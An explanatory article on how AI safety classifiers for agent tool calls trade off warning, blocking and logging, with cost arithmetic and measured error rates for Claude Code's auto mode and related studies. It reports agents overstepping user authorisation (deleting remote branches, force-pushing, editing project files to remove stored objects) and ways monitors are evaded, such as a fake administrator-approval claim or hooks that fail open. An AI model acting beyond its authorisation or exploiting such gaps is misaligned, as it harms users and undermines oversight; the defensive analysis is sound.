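# When AI safety classifiers should warn and when they should block

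## From a classifier's flag to an action

A safety classifier, or detector, is a model or rule that scores a request, an output or a proposed action for risk. Companies that run AI systems place classifiers between users, language models and the outside world to detect, for example, requests for malware or commands that would wipe a database. The operator must decide beforehand what happens when a classifier flags something. The options range from a log entry that someone reads days later to a refusal that stops the work immediately. The classifier and the response it triggers together make up a guardrail. Every classifier makes mistakes, so the choice of response also determines how much harm a mistake does and who bears it.

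The choice between warning and blocking matters most for agents, because they can take actions. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as a language model that reasons, tools it uses to act, and instructions that define its behaviour. A tool is a function that a developer makes available to the model, such as OpenAI's examples of looking up the weather or refunding a lost order. To use a tool, the model returns a tool call, which names the tool and supplies its inputs, and the surrounding software then runs the function. A guardrail can intervene after the model returns the call and before the software runs it.

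Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 post about the classifier that reviews tool calls in the company's coding agent, gives four reasons why an agent might propose something dangerous. The agent may be overeager and pursue the user's goal in a way the user didn't authorise, such as by using a password it happened to find. It may misjudge how much an action will affect. It may have read a prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker hid in a web page or file to divert the agent from the user's task. Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it does not currently see in practice.

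### Scores, thresholds and errors

Many classifiers give each item a numerical score. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, and a higher score means more confidence that the item breaks the rules. *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*, a Microsoft question-and-answer page, explains that these scores are not probabilities. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that four in five such items are harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and the software flags any item that scores above it. Other classifiers return only a verdict. The one in Claude Code is a language model, and its first pass outputs yes or no. Its threshold is implicit in the prompt, where Anthropic tells the model to "err on the side of blocking".

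Four quantities describe how well a classifier does. The counts below are invented, for a classifier that has checked 10,000 tool calls.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that the classifier fails to flag, here 20 in 100, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 99 in 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 in 179, or about 45%. Although the classifier wrongly flags only 1% of harmless items, it produces more false alarms than correct flags because harmless items are so much more common.

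A developer can measure a classifier's false positive rate and miss rate on separate test sets. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, also depends on the base rate, which the developer can measure only on live traffic. In a post on the full two-pass classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic reports a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees and a miss rate of 17% on 52 real overeager actions. The post doesn't include a base rate, so an outsider can't calculate the classifier's precision from it.

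### What one flag can set off

In one case from Anthropic's post, adapted from a log of incidents inside the company, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on the same code, stored either locally on the programmer's own machine or remotely on a server that colleagues usually share. The agent lists the remote branches, writes a pattern that matches the old ones, and proposes a command to delete them. The classifier flags the command because, according to Anthropic, the request was vague, the deletion is destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. But the user may also have meant exactly what the agent proposed, in which case the flag is a false positive.

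In log-only mode, the classifier runs on live traffic and records what it would have blocked, but the deletion goes ahead and neither the user nor the agent sees the flag. An administrator or security team receives it, perhaps days later. The reviewer has to spend time reading and dismissing any false positive. If the flag was right, the branches have already been deleted, but the organisation knows how it happened.

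The software can instead warn the model that proposed the action, by adding a line to the text the model is working from. Anthropic uses this response for prompt injection. A separate detector scans web pages, files and other tool results before the agent reads them. If something looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the detector attaches a warning to treat the content as suspect and follow the user's request. In the branch example, the warning would be that the deletion may exceed the request. The agent could then narrow the command, ask the user, or carry on regardless. A false positive uses some extra computation, and it does more harm if it leads the agent to abandon a job the user wanted done.

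Both of these are forms of advisory enforcement, in which the system records or shows a flag but the action can still go ahead. Blocking enforcement stops the action before it takes effect.

Warn and confirm lies between them. The user sees a warning that the command will delete branches on the shared server, and the command does not run until the user confirms it. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, the whole run pauses until a person approves or rejects the tool call. According to Speakeasy's *Guardrails*, the manual for a commercial product that polices agents, the product blocks the call if there is no way to ask for confirmation. After the user acknowledges a warning, it does not warn about the same call again for a grace period, so an immediate retry does not bring up a second warning. A false positive delays the user's task, perhaps by a few seconds, or by a whole night if the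 warning appears just after the user has gone home. The benefit is that the one person who knows which branches "old branches" meant gets to decide, provided that person reads the warning.

A denial stops the deletion, and the agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call. Anthropic includes a reason and an instruction to look for a safer path without trying to get round the block. The agent might then turn to the local branches instead, or ask the user. According to Anthropic's later documentation, the reason is usually just the name of the rule that matched, and the user also gets a notification and can approve the blocked action so that the agent may retry. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures, includes guardrails with a milder option. They can return corrective feedback, for example that a required input is missing, and the agent revises its plan and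 tries again. Once the agent has used up its retries, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history.

Anthropic says a false positive under this arrangement leads to a single retry. That is plausible when there is another way to do the task. It fits the example of the remote branches less well, because a user who did want them deleted has no safer alternative. That user has to step in and approve the deletion, and under Anthropic's current rules the approval must name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous.

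The harshest response ends the session. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, which documents the same toolkit, describes a "tripwire", an error that a guardrail can throw to the developer's program to halt the run. This prevents the deletion and everything else the agent had left to do, so a false positive also stops the rest of the user's task. Anthropic's March design reserved this response for repeated denials. After three in a row or twenty in total, the system stopped the model and brought in a human, or terminated the process if the agent was running unattended. According to Anthropic's later documentation, an unattended run that reaches the limit now continues without the denied action, while an interactive session goes back to asking the user for approval.

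In fallback, a less capable model answers a flagged request. Suppose a toxicologist in a chat asks Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, a question whose answer could be used in medicine or to poison someone. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that if the question is flagged, the software runs it again on a weaker model, Opus 5, in the same conversation. The user sees a notice, and the reply carries the name of the model that wrote it. If the flag is a false positive, the user may get a poorer answer, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Anthropic also bills for some blocked requests, including those about biology, even when the block came before any output, and it bills separately for the weaker model's reply. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead,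 and the user can edit the message or send it to the weaker model manually.

Falling back to a weaker model would do little to protect the branches, because a delete command does the same damage whichever model wrote it. Fallback suits risks that come from a strong model's knowledge or reasoning.

### Where the threshold sits and what a flag triggers

The threshold determines which items a classifier flags, and the response determines what happens to those items. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a screening service with a separate setting for each. The first is a confidence level, from "High", which flags only near-certain violations, to "Low and above", which flags anything with a slight sign of one. The second is the enforcement type, either "Inspect only" or "Inspect and block". A customer can log everything flagged at a very sensitive threshold and accept many false positives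 in the log, or block only near-certain violations and interrupt few people. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* describes a similar division. Sliders set the severity threshold for four categories of content, and for some other filters the customer chooses whether a detection only annotates the content or also blocks it.

Raising a classifier's threshold lowers its false positive rate but raises its miss rate, while changing the response to a flag leaves both rates the same and changes how much harm each error does. An operator whose users complain about wrongful blocks may raise the threshold when a gentler response would have worked better, and this can add many misses. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) tried every threshold for a type of guardrail that checks what influenced an agent's tool call. At the threshold that flagged no harmless actions, the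 guardrail missed 75% of unauthorised actions with a Llama model and 62.5% with a Gemma model. The test used only 48 unauthorised actions built from 24 base cases, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but any imperfect score would be expected to miss more when its threshold is raised to avoid false positives.

Some classifiers have no adjustable threshold. Llama Guard 3, a content-safety classifier from Meta, outputs "safe" or "unsafe", so its balance between false positives and misses is fixed. When *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) used the 8-billion-parameter version to judge agents, it flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless items. On prompt injections from AgentDojo, a test suite for agents, it caught only 54% and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless items. An operator who uses such a classifier unmodified can adjust only the response to a flag,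 and has reason to choose a different response for each kind of risk. Anthropic does this with its own classifiers. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a flag for offensive hacking sends the request to a weaker model, while a flag for distillation, here an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning, blocks the request.

### Flags that arrive too late

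All the blocking responses work only if the classifier finishes before the action takes effect. A detector that runs afterwards can log, warn or raise an alarm, but it can't prevent the branches from being deleted. Three of the detector categories in Speakeasy's product examine activity that has already happened, so the company says they "can only flag and never block". One of them covers destructive commands typed into a terminal, which would most likely include a branch deletion. The same limit applies to hooks in Claude Code, which are checks that users write themselves. A hook that runs before a tool call can block it, but one that runs after can only send the agent a warning because, as Anthropic notes, the tool already ran.

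A check that runs after a tool call can still stop the agent's next step. OpenAI's toolkit lets a guardrail inspect what a tool has returned and replace it with a rejection message before the agent reads it. This may prevent any harm if the tool fetched a web page containing a prompt injection, since fetching the page did no damage, but it can't reverse a deletion. When people can easily undo an action, reviewing it afterward may be enough. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside the user's project without consulting the classifier, reasoning that version control makes the changes reviewable.

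A guardrail that looks like a block may be only advisory because of timing. By default, OpenAI's toolkit saves time by checking user input while the agent runs, so the agent may use its tools before the check finishes. Developers who want to block those actions have to make the agent wait. A guardrail may also fail to block an action when its classifier errors or times out. It fails open if it allows the action in that case, and fails closed if it blocks it. Claude Code does both. When the server running Anthropic's own classifier returns no verdict on an action, the software denies the action, but when a user's hook times out before a tool call, the call by default continues to the normal permission checks. If a company relies on such a hook to protect its shared branches, the hook won't block a call when it times out unless someone has changed that default.

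## The arithmetic of warning and blocking

If a flag arrives before the action takes effect, the operator can log the flag and let the action run, warn someone, or block the action. The least harmful response depends on how likely the flag is to be right and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

Let p be the probability that a flagged action is harmful. H is the harm done if a harmful action goes ahead, and B is the cost of blocking a harmless one, such as the work a user loses. A warning costs w every time it appears, because someone has to stop and read it, and it averts a share e of the harms. H, B and w must be in the same unit, which could be dollars or minutes of an engineer's time. The expected loss from one flag is then:

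| Response | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Allow and log | pH |
| Warn | w + (1 − e)pH |
| Block | (1 − p)B |

Allowing a harmful action causes a loss of H, and blocking a harmless one causes a loss of B. A warning causes a loss of w whether or not the action is harmful, and it fails to prevent the harm in a fraction 1 − e of harmful cases.

Warning has a lower expected loss than allowing when w + (1 − e)pH < pH. Subtracting (1 − e)pH from both sides gives w < epH, which holds when p exceeds w/(eH). Blocking has a lower expected loss than warning when (1 − p)B < w + (1 − e)pH. Collecting the terms in p gives B − w < p(B + (1 − e)H), which holds when p exceeds (B − w)/(B + (1 − e)H).

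Suppose, for illustration, that H is 1,000, B is 10 and w is 1. If a warning averts 90% of harms, the operator should warn when p is between about 0.11% and 8.2%, only log the flag below that range, and block above it. But warnings may work much less well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands at a permission prompt. If e is 0.136, warning is best only when p is between about 0.74% and 1.03%.

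In that second case, the operator loses little by dropping warnings and choosing between logging and blocking. Blocking is then better when p exceeds B/(B + H), which is 0.99% here. In general, warning can be the best response at some p only if e exceeds w/B + w/H, which is 10.1% with these values. Warning is therefore never best when w is as large as B. This might happen when an unattended agent asks for confirmation and waits all night for an answer.

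Changing the costs moves the limits a long way:

| Situation | Warning is best if e = 0.9 | Warning is best if e = 0.136 |
|---|---|---|
| H = 1,000, B = 10 | 0.11% to 8.2% | 0.74% to 1.03% |
| A wrongful block costs little (B = 2) | 0.11% to 0.98% | Never; block above 0.20% |
| A wrongful block stops a long job (B = 100) | 0.11% to 49.5% | 0.74% to 10.3% |
| The harm is mostly reversible (H = 50, B = 10) | 2.2% to 60% | 14.7% to 16.9% |

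Anthropic claims that its coding agent usually needs only one retry after a wrongful denial, which would make B small. In that case, blocking makes sense even when about 99 flags in 100 are wrong. If a flag from the same classifier ended the session instead, B would be much larger and the classifier would need much better precision. The harm also differs between actions, so a single threshold for every tool call will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

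### Passing a case to someone else

Statisticians have studied a closely related rule since 1970, when Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to decide. Chow's reject option lets the classifier pass a doubtful case on, for instance to a person, for a fixed penalty c, where a wrong answer has a penalty of 1. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for two classes. The classifier answers "positive" if the probability of a positive is above 1 − c, "negative" if it is below c, and passes the case on otherwise. With c at 0.2, it decides alone only when one of the two classes has a probability above 80%.

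The three-way rule above gives exactly these limits if both errors have a loss of 1, a warning has a loss of c and every warning works. Chow's rule thus assumes that the person who receives the case never makes a mistake, and the upper limit depends heavily on that assumption. With H at 1,000 and B at 10, a warning that always works would be the best choice from 0.1% to 90%. If the warning fails one time in ten, the upper limit drops to 8.2%, because a tenth of the harm is 100 and a wrongful block counts as only 10.

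An operator who uses either rule doesn't need an exact probability, only an estimate accurate enough to put the case on the correct side of the limit. With c at 0.2, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs badly when the probability estimates contain large errors and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

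The costs can be just as hard to estimate. Few companies could say how much a wrongly blocked command costs them, let alone a leaked customer database. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes an alternative, which Pietraszek proposed in 2005, that doesn't require the operator to set a cost for passing a case on. The operator instead sets a maximum error rate for the cases the classifier decides itself, and the classifier decides as many cases as it can without exceeding that rate. A guardrail built this way would send the remaining cases to a person, so the operator would still need enough people to review them.

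### What the base rate does to a flag

When a classifier returns only yes or no, its precision is the best available estimate of p, and precision depends on the base rate. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 tool calls are dangerous. Anthropic's full two-pass classifier has a 0.4% false positive rate and a 17% miss rate, so on average it would flag about 8 of the dangerous calls and 40 of the harmless ones, a precision of 17%. Its first pass alone has an 8.5% false positive rate and a 6.6% miss rate, so it would flag about 9 dangerous calls and 849 harmless ones, a precision of about 1%. The table shows how much these precision figures depend on the assumed base rate.

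| Dangerous calls in 10,000 | Full classifier: true and false flags | Precision | First pass alone: true and false flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 and 40 | 68% | 93 and 842 | 10% |
| 10 | 8 and 40 | 17% | 9 and 849 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.8 and 40 | 2.0% | 0.9 and 850 | 0.11% |

If 10 in 10,000 calls are dangerous and the original illustrative costs apply, the operator should block whatever the full classifier flags, even though five flags in six are wrong. Each flag costs 8 on average if the operator blocks the action and 172 if the operator allows it. A warning costs 18 on average if it averts 90% of harms and 150 if it averts 13.6%.

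The best response is different for flags from the first pass alone. With good warnings, the operator should warn, because the expected loss per flag is 2.1, against 9.9 for blocking and 10.9 for allowing. With poor warnings, the expected loss from warning is 10.4, so blocking is slightly better, but the three responses are so close that a small change in any of the assumed losses would reverse the order.

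An operator can do better by treating the calls that both passes flag differently from those that only the first pass flags. In this example, the second pass clears about 810 of the calls that the first pass flags, and about one of those 810, or 0.13%, is dangerous. That is just above the 0.11% at which a good warning becomes worthwhile. The operator could block the calls that both passes flag and warn about the rest, though the gain would be tiny and the two miss rates come from only 52 test cases. If the warnings are poor, the operator should just log the rest.

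Intrusion detection systems, which look for signs of a break-in among huge numbers of harmless events, have the same problem. Axelsson (1999) argued that their false alarm rate limits their usefulness more than the share of attacks they catch does, and that this rate might have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 before a reasonable share of alarms were real. The agent example is less extreme because the assumed base rate is higher. If 10 in 10,000 calls are dangerous, the full classifier's false positive rate would have to fall from 0.4% to about 0.08% for half of its flags to be correct.

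*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same low base rate and notes that acting on every alarm is expensive, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle response. The three-way rule also supports a middle response, but only if it prevents enough harm to outweigh its downsides.

### When every answer is to reject

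When evidence is weak and a miss would be very harmful, blocking everything may do the least expected harm. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) reports this result for code review. The researchers collected 720 patches, or proposed code changes, two for each of 360 reported issues. One patch in each pair had passed an automated test and the other had failed. Four AI reviewers estimated the probability that each patch would fail. If accepting a bad patch does ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one, B/(B + H) is 1/11, and the policy with the least expected harm is to reject any patch whose chance of failing is about 9.1% or higher.

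The researchers compared two ways of applying that threshold. In the first, a single prompt gave the reviewer the error penalties and the threshold and asked for a probability and a decision. In the second, the reviewer estimated the probability without being given the penalties, and ordinary code combined that estimate with another model's score and applied the threshold. At 10:1, the second design rejected every patch, which lost exactly 1 per issue because each pair contained one good patch. The reviewers that were given the penalties accepted some patches and did worse, losing between 1.4 and 3.7 per issue.

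Three of those four reviewers mostly followed the threshold, making the decision it required for their own stated probabilities 88% to 98% of the time, but the probabilities were poor. Replacing equal costs with 10:1 costs in the prompt moved the estimate for the same patch by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. Much of that movement also appeared when the researchers repeated an unchanged prompt, and for DeepSeek's model they could not separate the effect of the costs from this variation between runs. The effect of the prompt was clearer with Mistral's model. In one set of 80 cases, it gave the threshold printed in the prompt as its probability 37 times, and it never gave that number when the prompt left it out. An operator who asks a language model for a risk score should therefore keep the costs out of the prompt and apply them afterwards in code.

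The test set contributed as much as the 10:1 ratio to the rejection of every patch. Half the patches in the set were chosen to be failing ones, so a reviewer needed strong evidence to bring any patch's chance of failing below 9.1%, and the evidence was weak. When its output was reduced to "warning" or "clear", the second model warned about 54.5% of the failing patches and cleared 65% of the passing ones. A cleared patch would still have about a 41% chance of failing. If only 5% of patches failed and the second model was equally accurate, even a patch with a warning would have a 7.6% chance of failing, and the same 10:1 rule would accept every patch.

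### The lowest possible rate of wrongful blocks

*What Can Be Enforced?*, a July 2026 paper by Shawn Ray, examines how few harmless actions a guardrail can block if it may miss only a given share of harmful ones. The guardrail ranks actions by how many times more common their evidence, such as a score, is among harmful actions than among harmless ones. It blocks the highest-ranked actions first and continues until it misses no more than the permitted share. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other rule using the same evidence blocks fewer harmless actions at that miss rate. An actual classifier may do much worse.

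New evidence can lower the limit. Ray took 123 tool calls from AgentDojo and presented each one twice with identical wording. In one version the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output, which made the call unauthorised under the test's policy. A classifier that sees only the call cannot tell the two versions apart. When the source was visible, a 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised version as riskier in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model gave both versions the same score in 108 pairs, so the extra evidence helped it little.

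Companies deploy Llama Guard 3 as a guardrail model, but it was a weak classifier on AgentDojo, where it caught 54% of injections and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless inputs. If those rates carry over from AgentDojo's written instructions to real tool calls, then in 10,000 calls with 10 attacks it would flag about 5 attacks and 999 harmless calls, a precision of 0.5%. Under the original costs, the operator should warn if warnings avert 90% of harms, only log the flags if warnings avert 13.6%, and not block in either case.

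### Guarantees that block everything

Some operators want a guaranteed limit on the miss rate as well as an average from a test, and Ray describes how to set a threshold that provides it. The developer collects n known violations, scores them with the classifier, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1) times the acceptable miss rate, rounded down. With 99 violations and an acceptable miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. The guarantee holds on average, provided that future violations resemble those in the sample.

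If the rounded number is zero, the sample is too small to support any threshold, and the guardrail blocks everything. This meets the guarantee because no violations get through. Ray set thresholds for 23 classifiers using half of the 35 violations from AgentDojo at a time. At a tolerated miss rate of 5%, all 23 classifiers blocked every item. At 10%, a classifier based on Google's Gemma 2 model missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless items.

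The developer needs more violations for a long task. Guaranteeing a 5% miss rate for a single action takes at least 19 violations. To keep the risk of any missed violation below 5% over 100 actions, the simplest version of the method divides the 5% among the actions, which raises the minimum to 1,999. Setting the threshold on whole tasks instead of single actions avoids this increase, but the developer then needs a sample of complete tasks that resemble future ones.

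Attackers can also make future violations look different from the sample. Ray added a 16-token claim that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rates of 8 of the 11 classifiers he tested by 20 to 60 percentage points. The Gemma classifier's miss rate rose from 23% to 80%. A guarantee based on the original violations would not have covered the altered ones.

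*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) separates certification, which bounds how often a system keeps to its rules, from enforcement, which constrains what the system does. A high certified rate doesn't show whether the guardrail stopped any particular action. A buyer offered a guarantee should therefore ask what share of harmless actions the guardrail blocked to achieve it.

### Errors over a whole session

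Coding agents may make hundreds of tool calls in a session, so a user may well see a false flag even if the false positive rate per call is low. If the rate is 0.4% and errors are independent, the chance that 100 harmless calls all pass is 0.996 to the power of 100, or 67%. The chance of at least one false flag is therefore 33% over 100 calls and 55% over 200. At the first pass's rate of 8.5%, at least one false flag in 100 calls is almost certain.

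Misses accumulate too, but more slowly because dangerous calls are rare. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous and the full classifier misses 17% of dangerous calls, the chance that at least one gets through in 200 calls is about 3.3%, compared with about 18% without a guardrail. The classifier would raise at least one false alarm in more than half of these 200-call sessions.

A classifier's errors are unlikely to be independent. An agent often repeats similar commands within a session, and the classifier reads much of the same conversation each time, so whatever led it to misjudge one command may lead it to misjudge the next. Block rates also vary widely with the kind of work. In Ray's results, one guardrail with a single threshold blocked 35% of calls in AgentDojo's Slack tasks, 32% in banking, 3% in office work and none in travel. These figures include correct blocks, but the office tasks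 had no successful attacks even without the guardrail.

If errors cluster, the same average rate produces fewer sessions with any false flag and more sessions with several. Clustering therefore affects limits on repeated denials, such as Anthropic's limit of three in a row. If errors are independent and occur on 0.4% of harmless calls, the chance that three given harmless calls in a row are all falsely flagged is about 6 in 100 million. But if a classifier is wrong about what the user authorised, three false flags in a row could be common.

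The choice of denominator can make the same guardrail look strict or lenient. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, sends some actions to a second agent for approval. Its illustrative snapshot has 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may work freely. The second agent reviewed the other 720 and denied 7. The approval rate is therefore about 99% for reviewed actions and 99.93% for all actions. The count of 7 doesn't separate correct denials from mistaken ones, so neither figure gives a false positive rate.

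Anthropic's 0.4% false positive rate has a related ambiguity. Claude Code allows many actions, such as reading files, without consulting the classifier, and Anthropic doesn't say whether its 10,000 test calls included them. If they did, the rate among calls the classifier reviewed would be higher than 0.4%.

Other sources give rates per session or run. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included a denial. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites earlier work in which monitors based on formal rules flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. Without knowing how many calls each run had, nobody can tell whether those monitors give more false alarms than a system that flags 0.4% of harmless calls. If errors were independent, 29.3% of runs would correspond to about 0.35% of calls with 100 calls per run, and to 1.7% with 20.

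### What changes once blocking is on

Log-only mode can't show what an agent would have done after a block. *What Can Be Enforced?* illustrates this with two imaginary systems that produce identical logs while nothing is blocked. Once blocked, the agent in the first system stops proposing harmful actions, while the agent in the second may propose a new one. An operator who wants to prevent all harm must therefore keep watching for further violations in the second system, and will wrongly block more actions there.

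Ray also ran an agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes with prompt injections, once without a guardrail and once with each of two guardrails. Without a guardrail, 45 attacks succeeded. A guardrail built on a 3-billion-parameter model cut this to 4, but it blocked 78% of all tool calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. A guardrail built on a 7-billion-parameter model, with a higher threshold, blocked only 12% of calls, but 30 attacks still succeeded, and the reduction from 45 was not statistically significant across the different kinds of task.

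In a further run, Ray compared 389 episodes with and without each guardrail. The stricter guardrail prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only when it was present. The lighter guardrail prevented 29, but 22 succeeded only when it was present, so reporting only the prevented attacks would hide that the net reduction was 7. Ray attributes the new successful attacks to blocks that led the agent to take a different course of action. Some of the differences could also come from ordinary variation between runs, which he reduced but did not eliminate.

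The paper adds a term, G, for the extra loss the operator expects later in the task from blocking an action instead of allowing it. Blocking is then worthwhile when p is at least (B + G)/(B + H). With H at 1,000 and B at 10, the threshold is 0.99% if G is zero. If a block tends to send the agent on detours that add a loss of 20, the threshold rises to about 3%. If a block tends to end an attack that would otherwise continue, G is negative and the threshold falls.

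Remembering earlier flags can help the guardrail estimate these later risks. In one of Ray's worked examples, a blocked agent makes a second proposal that always receives the same low score. This proposal is harmful 60% of the time if the first had a high score, but 2% if the first had a low one. With the overall risk held to 5%, the best guardrail that remembers the first score wrongly blocks an average of 0.55 actions per task, compared with 0.86 for the best one that uses only the current score and the step number.

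## Lowering false positives before anything is blocked

An operator can reduce wrongful blocks without choosing a gentler response by checking every flag a second time before acting on it. In two-stage classification, the first stage uses little compute, examines everything and has a low threshold for flagging. Flagged items go to a slower, more accurate second stage, and the guardrail responds only if that stage flags them too. A first-stage false positive that the second stage clears uses a little extra computing time, which the user may notice as a short delay.

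The false positive rates of the two stages multiply. If the first stage wrongly flags 10% of harmless items and the second confirms 5% of those flags, the system wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless items. Misses add up, because either stage can let a harmful item through. If the first stage misses 5% of harmful items and the second clears 10% of those that reach it, the system misses 14.5%. The second stage never receives an item that the first stage cleared, so developers usually set the first stage to flag too much.

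### How Claude Code reviews a tool call

Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most permission prompts, works this way, but most tool calls never reach the classifier. Anthropic exempts read-only tools, edits inside the project folder and actions on the user's always-allow list. Auto mode suspends entries on that list that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as blanket permission for Python, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise escape review. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, file changes elsewhere on the machine and tasks the agent hands to other agents.

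The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence the verdict, and it removes tool outputs because they can contain prompt injections. But if the agent tries to delete "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name by running a query or made it up.

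Anthropic also tried adding the explanations and tool outputs, which made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. The classifier had its lowest miss rate with tool calls alone, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The input therefore includes the user's messages largely to prevent false positives.

Following the prompt, the classifier first compares the action with more than twenty block rules, covering actions such as irreversible deletion, disabling logs and searching for passwords. It then applies a short list of exceptions for harmless actions that match a rule, such as installing a package the project already lists. Finally, it considers whether the user authorised the action. Under Anthropic's instructions, anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

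If the quick yes-or-no first pass flags the action, a second pass runs the same prompt with the final instruction changed to ask for careful reasoning. The rest of the input is identical, so the server can reuse most of the work from the first pass.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic ran both versions on three test sets:

| Test set | Measure | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
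| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass clears about 95% of the first pass's false positives. It also clears about 11% of the overeager actions and about 4% of the leaks that the first pass caught.

The 17% is the least certain of the final figures. It corresponds to 9 misses in 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of cases, since 3 in 52 is 5.8% and 4 in 52 is 7.7%. Anthropic doesn't explain this, but averaging over repeated runs could produce it.

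The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing from the set, and a classifier may also be more likely to miss them. Anthropic also tuned the first pass on these cases and used them to compare different inputs, so the miss rates may be somewhat lower than they would be on new cases. Anthropic doesn't describe how it established that the 10,000 ordinary calls were harmless. If some of the roughly 40 blocked calls should have been blocked, the real false positive rate is below 0.4%.

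In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent might force-push, which overwrites the existing history of the code. The user never mentioned overwriting anything. Anthropic tried to correct this in the prompt but found no change that did more good than harm, presumably because a stricter reading of consent also blocks actions the user did want.

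### A test built on ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, tested auto mode on this kind of judgement in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave an agent 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. They varied how explicitly each request was worded, how many targets it could refer to, and whether the targets belonged to a low-impact or high-impact system. The agent worked in an isolated environment with simulated command-line tools.

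Under a fixed rule, the ticket number, owner and system determined which targets each request authorised. For instance, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" covered one particular job, but not a colleague's job with a very similar name. Claude Opus labelled each action according to the rule. A human checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44.

The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those, a miss rate of 81.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 87%. It blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions, a false positive rate of 19.8%. These totals combine actions that the classifier reviewed with file edits that skipped it:

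| Actions | Unauthorised actions allowed | Miss rate | Authorised actions blocked | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 64 of 91 | 70.3% | 22 of 69 | 31.9% |
| File edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 | 100% | 0 of 42 | 0% |
| All | 115 of 142 | 81.0% | 22 of 111 | 19.8% |

The unreviewed edits raise the overall miss rate and lower the overall false positive rate, since auto mode could not block any of them.

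Of the 51 unauthorised edits, 49 came from the task of removing stored files. When the agent couldn't find the usual command-line tool, it opened the project file that listed the stored objects and deleted entries from it. The test counted this as deleting the objects, though in most real projects editing a local list wouldn't delete anything from cloud storage. Ji and colleagues argue that the gap matters where project files do control live systems, as when a company defines its servers in code. Version control, Anthropic's reason for the exemption, is also a weaker safeguard if an automated session applies the edit before anyone looks at it. The version of Claude Code used for *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an October study of approval systems for coding agents, still had the exemption.

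Reviewing every edit would close the gap, but it would also expose a very common and mostly harmless action to the classifier's false positives. An operator could instead require review only for edits to files that control live systems.

The edits explain only part of the high miss rate. The classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed and 32% of the authorised ones, so a block was no evidence that an action was unauthorised. The two rates are close partly because they combine different tasks. Service restarts produced 13 of the 22 false positives, and the agent often retried blocked commands one at a time, which added to the count. In job cancellation, auto mode did distinguish the two groups, blocking 15 of 32 unauthorised actions and 6 of 57 authorised ones.

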